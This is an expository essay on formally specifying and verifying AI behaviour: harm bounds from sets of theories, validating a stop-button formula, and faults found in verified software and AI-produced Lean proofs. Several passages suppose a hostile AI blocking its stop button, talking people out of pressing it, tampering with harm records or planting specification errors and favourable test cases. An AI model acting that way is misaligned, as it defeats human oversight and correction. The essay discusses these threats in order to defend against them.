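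F could require the AI to benefit the person in this game. This requirement has a definite meaning only if M identifies the person, their reward function and how their preferences are connected to their behaviour. The rules of the game are short, and a reader can easily see from them that the AI is supposed to serve this person's preferences and has to learn what they are.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data do not determine a unique reward function, even in unlimited amounts. A patient who always refuses a drug might dislike its side effects or wrongly believe they are allergic to it. Someone who only saw the refusals could never tell which. The AI can ask, but it needs assumptions about how truthful and well informed the answers are. F could require the AI to do well under every reward function that still fits the evidence. That would protect the patient from a wrong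 guess, but it might rule out most useful actions.

### Bounding the risk with a set of theories

An AI could consider many theories of how the world works and what counts as harm, instead of settling on one interpretation. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee always uses its most pessimistic member's estimate, it never underestimates the risk.

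To keep far-fetched theories from blocking everything, the method drops those that the data have made very unlikely. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is then:

*true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory that remains*

For example, four theories might start with a probability of 25 per cent each and look like this after some observations:

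| Theory | Probability now | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 30% |
| D | 5% | 90% |

The weighted average risk is 8.6 per cent, so a safeguard that used the average with a limit of 10 per cent would allow the action. The bound is 30 per cent with α = 0.1, which excludes theory D, and 90 per cent with α = 0.04, which includes it. A safeguard that used either bound with the same limit would block the action.

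Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every time and for every action with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory. In the example, that probability is at least 60 per cent for α = 0.1 and at least 84 per cent for α = 0.04. If the true theory's starting probability had been one in a million, neither value of α would give any guarantee.

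The theorem holds even if conditions change, which is a strength because an AI's surroundings will. But it assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start and that the AI can calculate the probabilities exactly. In practice, a neural network would estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an AI from finding actions whose risk the network underestimates.

The method was tested on a game in which an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times and "dies" if a reward is too high. With a small α, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large α, it died often. Even a safeguard given the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was 10 per cent per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of dying.

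This method doesn't require developers to define harm, but it does require a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. People can read the rule for combining theories, but they can find out what the system counts as harmful only if the theories are readable too. If a neural network represents the theories only implicitly, reading F shows how cautious the system is but not which outcomes it treats as harmful.

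A deeper problem is that data about harm come from records. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. Bengio and colleagues reply that, if α is small enough, both theories will very probably stay in the set while the records are accurate. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the safeguard can then block the first attempt to tamper. But somebody has to make sure the list includes such a theory, and a very small α also made the safeguard block almost everything in the game.

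### Using a list to buy time

Dalrymple does not expect a list of forbidden outcomes to be enough permanently. *Safety First* reports the hope that a suitable list could keep an AI safe for a few weeks at a time while people work on the harder problem of specifying what they want. Gaps in the list would then matter less, because an AI would have little time to exploit them and people could add what they had missed.

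This works only if the damage from a gap in the list is reversible and people can still replace F at the end of each period. An AI could obey a list that rules out blackouts and epidemics while making itself impossible to switch off. So the list would also need to protect people's ability to correct the AI, which brings back the difficulties of defining corrigibility.

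## How a specification is checked against what people meant

No proof can show that a formula matches what people meant, because what they meant is not a formal statement. If someone wrote the intention down as a second formula and proved the two equivalent, they would still have to check that the second formula matches what people meant.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct specification as one that allows exactly the behaviours its user intends. Only the user can say which those are, and sometimes the user hasn't decided. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and many people would notice the ambiguity only when they saw both.

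Validation therefore means collecting evidence. Suppose people want this:

*Whenever stop is pressed, the agent eventually halts.*

In linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for describing how systems behave over time, the requirement becomes:

*always (stop implies eventually halted)*

"Always" means at every moment from the start onwards, and "eventually" means now or at some later moment. An AI could deliver an agent with a valid proof that it meets this formula, and the agent could still do any of the following:

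- block the button so that nobody can press it
- halt a thousand years after someone presses it
- halt for one second and then carry on

### How well people read formal specifications

The most obvious method is to have experts read the formula. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which resembles LTL but can also express time limits and measured quantities. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

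Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among the three answers. They did fairly well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped there. A reader of the stop formula could likewise imagine an agent that halts promptly and approve the formula on that basis.

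Participants preferred specifications written in English, but they were no more accurate with them than with formulas or decision trees. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Most participants were new to the task and earned at most $50, so a careful team of specialists should do better, though how much better is unclear. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the authors.

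Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied people with training in LTL. They started the project after a research talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience seemed to notice. After a first round with 90 students, which produced the questions, they ran three more:

| Participants | Wrong when putting LTL into English | Wrong when putting English into LTL |
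|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The formulas were short and described simple things, such as three coloured lights. The most common mistake in writing them was leaving out an "always". Without it, the stop formula would cover only the first moment, and the agent could ignore every later press.

Programmers have similar trouble with specifications in a language they use every day. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers whether AI-written assertions correctly described what a function did. The programmers were right about 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both.

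In both this study and the capture-the-flag experiment, people were worse at rejecting bad specifications than at approving good ones. Approving a bad specification is the more dangerous error when the specification is meant to constrain an AI. Siu and colleagues suggest showing readers examples of what a specification allows, or having them choose among several specifications. Most of the methods below give reviewers something more concrete than a formula to judge.

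### Translation back into plain language

A second person or an AI can translate the formula back into English for people to compare with the original request. A careful translation of the stop formula might read: "If stop is pressed, the agent is halted at that moment or later. There is no deadline, and nothing is required if stop is never pressed." This makes the first two faults easy to see, whereas a looser translation, such as "the agent halts when stop is pressed", would hide them.

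A translator who already knows the request may write the looser version without noticing. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, therefore have one AI model translate the specification into English without seeing the request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. In one pair, the request was for a program that removes the first item of a list, but the specification described removing the last, and the error was clear in the blind translation.

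The score is the average of the share of good specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones caught. The two-step method scored 88 to 93 per cent, depending on the language, while a single model that saw both the request and the specification scored 80 to 84. When the translator could see the request, the share of faulty specifications caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

The advantage may depend on the model. In a variant where the second model also saw the specification, the strongest model did about as well in a single step once it had the same hints. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, Mathesis, in which translating back did worse than asking directly. All their specifications were short enough to read at a glance, so the results are weak evidence about long ones.

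In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, plain-language explanations did not help programmers overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and made programmers more confident than they were without one. A plain-language translation is therefore most useful when someone compares it with the request line by line.

### Cases that should pass and cases that should fail

People can also write down particular behaviours, decide which are acceptable, and check whether the formula agrees. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, supply such cases for 189 programming tasks in Lean. One task is to remove the item at position 2, counting from zero, from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The right output is 1, 2, 4, 5. Three wrong outputs each test a different clause of the specification:

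- 1, 2, 4 is too short.
- 2, 2, 4, 5 changes an item before the gap.
- 1, 2, 4, 4 changes an item after it.

If the specification lacked one of these clauses, the corresponding wrong output would pass.

Such cases can reveal what reviewers miss. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for finding the items that two lists have in common. It required every item in the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated tests with altered outputs showed that it was too weak. Like the first sorting specification, it would accept an empty list for any input.

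For the stop button, the cases might be these:

| Behaviour | Should it pass? | Does it meet the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses stop, and the agent halts after five seconds and stays halted | Yes | Yes |
| Someone presses stop, and the agent never halts | No | No |
| The agent blocks the button and keeps running | No | Yes |
| Someone presses stop, and the agent halts after a thousand years | No | Yes |
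| Someone presses stop, and the agent halts for one second and then carries on | No | Yes |

The last three rows show the three faults. The second row has to describe the agent's whole future because the agent might still halt after any finite trial ends, so no such trial can show that it breaks the formula. This is a sign that the formula needs a deadline.

The method depends on someone thinking of the right cases. Donaldson recommends fuzzing specifications as well as programs, which could turn up cases that nobody had thought of. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which looks for ambiguity by finding inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree, then prompts the user to say which output is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it.

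### Animation

Animation means stepping through the behaviours a specification allows, one event at a time. ProB, a tool for the specification languages B and Event-B, lists the events that can happen in the current state. The user picks one, and ProB shows the new state and an updated list.

To animate the stop button, someone could write a small model with the events *press*, *block*, *work*, *halt* and *resume*. After *press*, the list of available events still includes *work*, no matter how many times the user picks it. After *block*, *press* disappears from the list. After *halt*, the user can immediately pick *resume*. Even someone who can't read LTL would find all three faults in a few minutes of clicking.

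However, the user can explore only a few paths by hand and might never find a harmful sequence in a model with thousands of possible events.

### Trivial success and deliberate changes

If nobody can ever press the button, the agent meets the formula trivially. A program can check for this by replacing the part after "implies" with something impossible:

*always (stop implies false)*

This formula means that nobody ever presses stop. If the agent provably meets it too, we can't conclude anything from the proof of the original formula about whether the agent halts. Computer scientists call this check vacuity detection. It would catch an agent that blocks the button from the start, but not one that leaves the button alone for an hour and then blocks it, because someone could press stop during that hour. It would also miss the thousand-year delay.

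People can also check a specification by searching for a useless or harmful system that meets it. Amster and colleagues describe how AlphaVerus, a system that trains AI to write verified code, tries to find a trivial program that satisfies each specification. If it finds one, the specification is too weak. For an alignment solution, people could ask a separate AI to find the most damaging agent that still meets F. A hostile AI might carry out the same search.

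People can also make small, deliberate changes to an agent and check whether the specification rejects the result. For example, they might take an agent that halts promptly and add a delay of a minute, then a year, then a thousand years. The stop formula accepts every version, so it evidently doesn't limit delays.

People can also test the cases by changing the formula. Suppose someone deletes "always", and every case in the table has its press at the first moment. The results stay the same, so the table needs a case with a later press. Some changes, such as swapping the two halves of an "and", don't affect the meaning, and people have to recognise these so they don't mistake unchanged results for a missing case.

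### Expected consequences and a false Fermat's Last Theorem

If a specification is right, certain simpler statements should follow from it. For the stop button, one might be:

*If someone presses stop at noon, the agent is not running at one minute past.*

No valid proof can derive this from the original formula. A search for a counterexample might find an agent that halts at five past twelve, and people would see that they had forgotten to include a deadline. They still have to judge whether they want each consequence, but a single consequence can be much easier to understand than the whole specification.

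This method also catches statements that are too strong. Kevin Buzzard's guide on Xena gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the statement implies that 0 + 0 is not 0, so it is false. Lean compiles it without an error because it is a meaningful statement. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero fixes it.

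Nobody could have proved the false version, so an attempt at a proof would probably have exposed the mistake. Buzzard makes a similar point about the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. An AI wrote the formal definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks Axiom's system proving the formal statement is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Leaving a group out of the list, for example, would make the theorem false.

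This reassurance doesn't apply to mistakes that make a statement weaker. All three faults in the stop formula make it easier to satisfy, and therefore easier to prove. An AI trying to get a bad solution accepted would look for mistakes of this kind.

### Comparing independent versions

Two people or AI systems can formalise the same request separately, and a program can then check whether their formulas are equivalent. Suppose a second engineer writes that the agent must halt within ten seconds of a button press. The program could show that only the first engineer's version allows an agent to halt after eleven seconds. The engineers would then have to ask what deadline people wanted. If both engineers had forgotten that an agent might block the button, comparing their formulas wouldn't reveal the omission.

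AI systems often make the same mistakes. In one test, Dai and colleagues asked a model for 30 specifications of a program that finds the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and returns −1 if there is none. Eight specifications wrongly allowed −1 as an answer for every list and only five were correct, so choosing the most common version would have selected a wrong one.

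Dai and colleagues tried to make the errors more independent by having the model write in two specially constructed formal languages, which could express the same things but divided them up differently. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, compared with 25 per cent when both used an ordinary language. On a harder set, the figure fell from 10 per cent to 6. The method accepted specifications for only 30 per cent of tasks in the first set and 9 per cent in the second. Between a fifth and a half of the accepted specifications were wrong, depending on the model and the tasks. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones might do better.

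Disagreement between formalisations can also be useful, because it can reveal a gap in the request. One task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word. In one language, all ten formalisations counted an empty word as a match, while in the other, eight out of ten excluded it. The request did not cover this case, so only its author could decide.

### A repaired stop button

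After these checks, people might write this:

*Whenever stop is pressed or the button is blocked, the agent halts within ten seconds and stays halted until a person restarts it.*

"Blocked" means that someone who tried to press the button could not get a stop signal through, whatever the reason. The agent therefore gains no running time by blocking the button. Many emergency stops in factories work this way, so a cut wire stops the machine just as pressing the button does. A simpler repair would require that the button never be blocked, but then an agent that halted at once when a lorry severed the cable would break the rule despite having done nothing wrong.

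The repaired version gets every row of the table right, but formalising it can introduce another error. In LTL, "halted until restarted" also requires that a restart eventually happens, so an agent that stays halted forever because nobody restarts it violates the formula. About half of the 57 students in the study by Greenman and colleagues missed this requirement, as did nine of the 11 in the last round and two of the researchers. A case in which nobody restarts the agent would reveal the problem. The usual solution is a weaker form of "until" that doesn't require a restart.

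An agent that talks people out of pressing the button still satisfies the repaired version. Most of these methods would find that fault only if someone included persuasion among the cases or in the model, although an AI searching for the most damaging agent might suggest including it. Some definitions of corrigibility require the person to stay properly informed, which is meant to rule out this kind of persuasion.

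### AI systems that write and review specifications

AI systems have quickly become better at writing specifications. When Ye and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models in 2025, the best, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strict for 52 per cent of tasks.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test with 161 problems in Lean. The AI had to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people, and then write a program that provably met the hidden one. The best early systems completed one problem.

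*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with AI agents based on three newer models. The best agent still produced an equivalent specification for only 67 problems, mainly because 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were faulty. The CLEVER team agreed after reviewing each case. On another 13 problems, the request had more than one reasonable reading, and the AI chose a different one from the human-written specification.

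The agents judged that the best of them had written a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues inspected that agent's work and found its reasoning reliable, but nobody outside the project confirmed these verdicts. The evidence that AI can find faults in specifications is stronger, because the CLEVER team accepted all 80 findings despite having reason to defend its own work.

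The agents could produce valid proofs even when the specifications were faulty. The agent based on Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. In two other cases, it proved its own specification equivalent to a faulty one because no program could satisfy either. Equivalence here means that exactly the same programs meet both specifications, which is trivially true if no program meets either. Vacuity can therefore undermine a comparison between specifications as well as a proof about an agent.

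Letting an AI validate its own specification is riskier, because if it has misunderstood the request, it may repeat the misunderstanding in its translation, test cases and review. A hostile AI could introduce the same errors on purpose and choose only test cases that make its formula look right. Asking another AI for its opinion helps, but that AI can miss errors too. According to Amster and colleagues, an AI judge missed a quarter of the specification failures that *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) caught by running the specifications on test cases.

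People can reduce these risks by writing the cases and expected consequences before they see the AI's specification. They can also have an ordinary program run the cases and check for vacuity, so that the results do not depend on the AI's honesty. An AI from a different developer can then look for behaviours that the specification should forbid but allows. If it finds one, people can confirm the problem without trusting that AI. If it reports none, they cannot tell whether the specification is sound or the second AI missed something or is hiding what it found.

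## How long specifications are and how often they are wrong

Mathematicians and programmers already rely on proofs that nobody could read in full. Their experience shows how much reading they avoid by using a proof checker and what kinds of mistakes it doesn't catch.

### What people read and what they can skip

Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the best case. Its statement is one line of Lean, while the proof that Anthropic published takes 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The line relies on definitions of whole numbers and powers that Mathlib already contained, and a comparison program confirmed that the statement matches Mathlib's own. Andrew Wiles's first version of a proof, in 1993, was much harder for people to check. Several mathematicians had been checking it intensively for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles needed about a year to repair.

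Statements become much longer when Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. Buzzard's guide on Xena gives two examples. The file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines of Lean from outside Mathlib, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions a reader has to study. The Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, takes one sentence to state on paper because mathematicians have already learned the definitions, but stating it in Lean currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

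Software specifications are long for a different reason. The specification of the seL4 kernel is about 4,900 lines long. It describes the effect of every request a program can make to the kernel, down to the request's binary encoding (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). The CompCert figures come from Donaldson.

| Result | What people have to read | What they can skip |
|---|---|---|
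| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 line, plus familiar definitions | 13 million lines of proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | The proof and the other imported lines |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines of definitions | Nothing yet, because nobody has proved it |
| seL4 kernel | About 4,900 lines of specification | 7,500 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof |
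| CompCert compiler | At most 4,000 lines defining the languages | 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of proof |

For both programs, the specification is more than half as long as the code, so Turner's complaint that a specification is a second program, about as long as the first, was close to right. The seL4 figure also leaves out code that the original proof did not cover. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the kernel's developers, this was 1,200 lines that start the kernel up and 600 lines written directly for the processor. Someone who read that code as well as the specification would read about 6,700 lines to avoid reading 7,500 lines of C.

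The main benefit of the seL4 proof was greater confidence. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Readers who care about only one property may not need to read the full specification. Klein and colleagues explain that many security properties proved about the specification automatically hold for the C code too. A reader can then concentrate on the statement of that property and the definitions it uses.

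An alignment specification would be as short in formal terms as Fermat's Last Theorem only if it were very narrow, like the no-crash rule that Anthropic proved for 123 software libraries. For an AI that acts among people, the specification F would be more like the Hodge conjecture, which is short in ordinary language but long once its terms are defined. Mathlib will eventually include the geometry needed to define those terms, and experts will agree on it, but no comparable library defines harm or consent, and experts do not agree on either.

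The world model M would be more like seL4's specification, because it would have to describe what happens in many different situations. But M would be harder to write. The seL4 team designed their kernel to be easy to verify, and could change it when part of it was hard to describe. People writing a world model have to describe a society that nobody designed to be easy to verify.

Specifications can be hard to write as well as long. Donaldson has found writing them harder than Hall suggests in a well-known article on the "myths" of formal methods, where Hall argues that any practising engineer should know enough mathematics to write a specification.

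### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, which had worked an average of three hours on each result. Many of the papers came with Lean code. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says OpenAI was implicitly asking people to accept these results as true, provided each Lean statement matched the one in the paper.

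Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI published with Lean code, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so Lean has not checked the full result. OpenAI had never claimed that Lean had checked the full results, only that the code went with the papers. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the papers before some of the Lean work was complete.

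The 13 per cent figure measures how often people would be misled if they assumed that a paper with Lean code had a machine-checked main theorem. It is not an error rate, because the theorems in the Lean code are still proved and the papers may also be right. More mismatches could turn up, since nobody has systematically compared the statements for many of the other results, although Buzzard has no reason to expect problems there. Lean code still seems worth having, as a sign error has led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

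The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers and a Lean proof intended to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A disproof needs only one "exotic" sphere, a space with the overall shape of an ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean checked the existence of one such sphere. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist. A reader who heard that "the result is checked in Lean" could easily think Lean had checked both claims.

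Even when a statement looks right, a definition it relies on may be wrong. *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, demonstrates this with several tiny Lean files. One defines prime numbers without requiring them to be at least 2, and proves that 1 is prime. Another redefines the plus sign so that 2 + 2 = 5 is true. Lean's own checking tool and nanoda both accept these files because the proofs are valid. Someone reading the definitions would spot either trick in seconds, but a similar omission among 5,600 lines would be much easier to miss.

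### Written arguments and Lean proofs

An AI that supplies a formal proof will often also supply an explanation in ordinary language. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented both a written proof and a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by making a smooth flow infinitely fast at some point.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the written proof and the Lean version do not match. One difference, described in a news report by Nathan Reed (2026), is in Lemma 8.6, an intermediate step, where a quantity is below m + 4 in the written proof but below m + 5 in the Lean version.

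Bastounis and colleagues separate two tasks that people often confuse:

- **Proving a given statement:** someone has already translated a theorem into Lean correctly, and the AI has to turn a written argument into a proof that Lean accepts.
- **Translating a text faithfully:** the AI has to preserve the meaning of every definition, statement and argument.

An AI can prove a theorem in Lean without establishing that the written proof is correct. Suppose the theorem is true but its written proof contains a sign error that invalidates the argument. The AI could correct the sign or find a different argument, and Lean would accept the result without revealing the error in the written proof.

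Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. Mathematicians sort the problems that no program can solve into levels of difficulty. Deciding whether any given program will finish is on the first level, and resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is above every level. This result applies only to a single method that would have to work on all texts. People can still translate a particular text correctly, since they can ask its author what an ambiguous sentence means.

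None of this casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked. Hansen told reporters that the team was not calling the written proof either correct or wrong, and that both versions may well solve the problem. To trust the result, mathematicians need to read the theorem's statement and its definitions, as with any other Lean proof. Reed goes too far in concluding that they must first read the Lean version line by line. They would have to compare the two versions line by line only if they wanted Lean's check to apply to the written argument as well.

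The written argument may be the only part of an alignment solution that people can follow. If it differs from the checked proof, engineers who use it to predict how a change will affect the solution could be relying on reasoning that no program has checked, even though the theorem is true.

### A different Navier–Stokes problem

The statement of the Navier–Stokes problem caused a separate dispute. Charles Fefferman wrote the official description in 2000 for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that one permitted option, C, lets a solution include an external force on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a carefully contrived force to make the flow break down, but most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no such force.

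Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians proved that its method cannot work without the force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre concludes that "the Clay Problem is settled", but that the main problem about the equations remains open. Not everyone regards the force as a loophole. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach, points out that every real fluid is under some external force.

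A leading expert wrote this specification for a community that cared about the answer, and it was public for 26 years. It still allowed a solution that many experts in that community considered beside the point. The proof and the written statement agree, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. For mathematicians, such a mistake leads to some disappointment and perhaps an argument about prize money. If F allowed a solution as unwelcome as option C, a hostile AI would have good reason to choose it.

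### Faults in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but code review and testing still found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to users.

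The engineer Derek Jones posted the study's abstract to a mailing list about system safety. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, replied that the abstract alone might mislead people, and quoted more of the paper. The bugs the study found were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools and in the "shim layer", the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

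Slides from the University of Washington, where researchers built Verdi, describe its shim as thin and list it among the things users must trust, along with the operating system, the proof assistant and the programming language OCaml. A bug in a thin shim can still do a lot of damage, because all of the verified program's input from the outside world passes through it.

Lecture notes on the study, MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. Their example is the guarantee that a system carries out each request at most once. If a bank customer sends a payment and the network delivers the message twice, a system whose specification omits this guarantee could pay twice and still meet its specification.

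CompCert did well in a similar test. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published results from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and detects compilers that translate them differently from the rest. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They traced CompCert's mistranslations to a part that had no proof. They also found that its model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced numbers that were too large and the assembler rejected them. After CompCert's developer fixed the faults, Csmith found no further mistranslations in about six years of processor time.

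Wi-Fi provides a case where the theorem held and the system was still insecure. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK, which works like this:

1. The attacker blocks the phone's fourth message.
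2. The router assumes that its third message got lost, and sends it again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time, and resets the counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different.
4. The phone encrypts new packets with combinations of key and counter that it has already used, which can let the attacker work out what they contain.

The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem is still true. The researchers' model did not specify when a device should install the key, or that it should install it only once.

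### The libcrux dispute

Libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. It includes an implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He discusses two recent libcrux bugs, both in unverified code, and writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He stresses that libcrux is still a pre-release version, that only some of its modules have proofs, and that users must also trust the compiler and the verification tools. He describes HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years,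 its developers twice found mistakes in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, although the library has 245,000 lines of verified source code.

Symbolic Software then looked for bugs in the verified part of libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses the name "CE Labs" for Cryspen, reports three:

- **A wrong constant in the specification.** To decompress a number, ML-KEM multiplies it by 3,329, divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this rounding by adding half the divisor before it divides. The specification instead added 1,664, which is the right number for compression. When the divisor is 2, zero should decompress to zero, but the specification gave 1,664 ÷ 2 = 832.
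- **A missing conversion in the specification.** One formula added two polynomials written in different forms without first converting one of them, rather like adding feet to metres.
- **A false lemma.** It claimed that certain numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit.

In the first two cases, the program was right but the specification was wrong. Nobody noticed because, by default, Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the modules as fully verified.

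Running the checker would probably have exposed the false lemma and both mistakes in the specification. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the program met the wrong specification, but a valid proof can't show that a correct program meets a specification that contradicts it. The attempted proof would have failed, and someone would have had to find out why.

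Each side is partly right. None of the three findings is a fault in the running program, so they don't contradict Bhargavan's claim about the code. But users who relied on the documentation would have trusted proofs that nobody had checked. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the dispute. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then later adopted them.

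*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, lists thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. By April, the count had reached sixteen in Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), which listed unsound axioms among the causes. Such axioms can make false statements provable.

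### Where the faults were

The software faults can be sorted by where they occurred:

| System | Specification | Assumptions | Parts without a checked proof | Proved core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | Some of the 16 bugs | Wrong ones about unverified parts | Shim layer and tools | None found |
| CompCert | None reported | Size of numbers in PowerPC instructions | Part of the compiler | None found |
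| WPA2 key exchange | No rule against installing a key twice | None reported | Not applicable | Theorem still true |
| HACL\* | Two mistakes in nine years | None reported | Connecting code | None reported |
| libcrux | Two mistakes in ML-KEM | Unsound axioms | Wrappers, platform code and a false lemma | None reported |

The last column is strong evidence that checked proofs do what their users expect, though this is partly true by definition, since people blame the specification whenever a proved program does something they did not want. Proof assistants have had bugs, but none of these failures came from a bug in a proof assistant's kernel.

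The table also supports Dougherty's claim that proofs show people where to look for the remaining faults. An AI that wanted to get a harmful solution accepted would also know where to look for them.

These cases do not give a general error rate, because nobody has counted all the specifications ever written. They suggest that the rate depends on whether a specification can be compared with a published standard and how long it has been in use. HACL\* implements published standards and has been in wide use for years, and its specifications had two known mistakes. People wrote 161 specifications specially for the CLEVER benchmark, and 80 turned out to be faulty. A formal specification of an AI's behaviour would at first be more like those in CLEVER, because it would have no published standard to compare it with and no history of use.

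However, people may not find every mistake even after years of use. WPA2 was protecting most of the world's Wi-Fi networks when the KRACK attack appeared, twelve years after the proof.

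## Whether the world model must itself be understood

The theorem about WPA2 was true of a model that differed from real phones. The philosopher James Fetzer had argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no proof can rule out such a difference. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and people know how those behave only from experience, which always leaves some uncertainty.

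Many computer scientists were outraged. The letter *Editorial Process Verification* complained that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, which had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) reviewed the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He agreed with Fetzer about the limit but disagreed about how much it matters. The same limit applies whenever people use mathematics to describe the world, and engineers have unusually good models of computers.

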